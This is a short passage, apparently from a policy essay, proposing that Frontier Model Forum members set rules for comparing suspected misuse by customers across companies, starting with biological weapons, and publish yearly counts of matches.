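The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) could probably start soonest, because its six members already have a contract and a private channel. In February it said it would set up further channels with governments and others as needed. Before matching customers, members would have to agree on which suspicions justify a comparison and what a recipient may do with a match. They could begin with biological weapons, where commercial motives matter least, and publish yearly counts like Lantern's. Those counts should include the number of matches that produced nothing useful.
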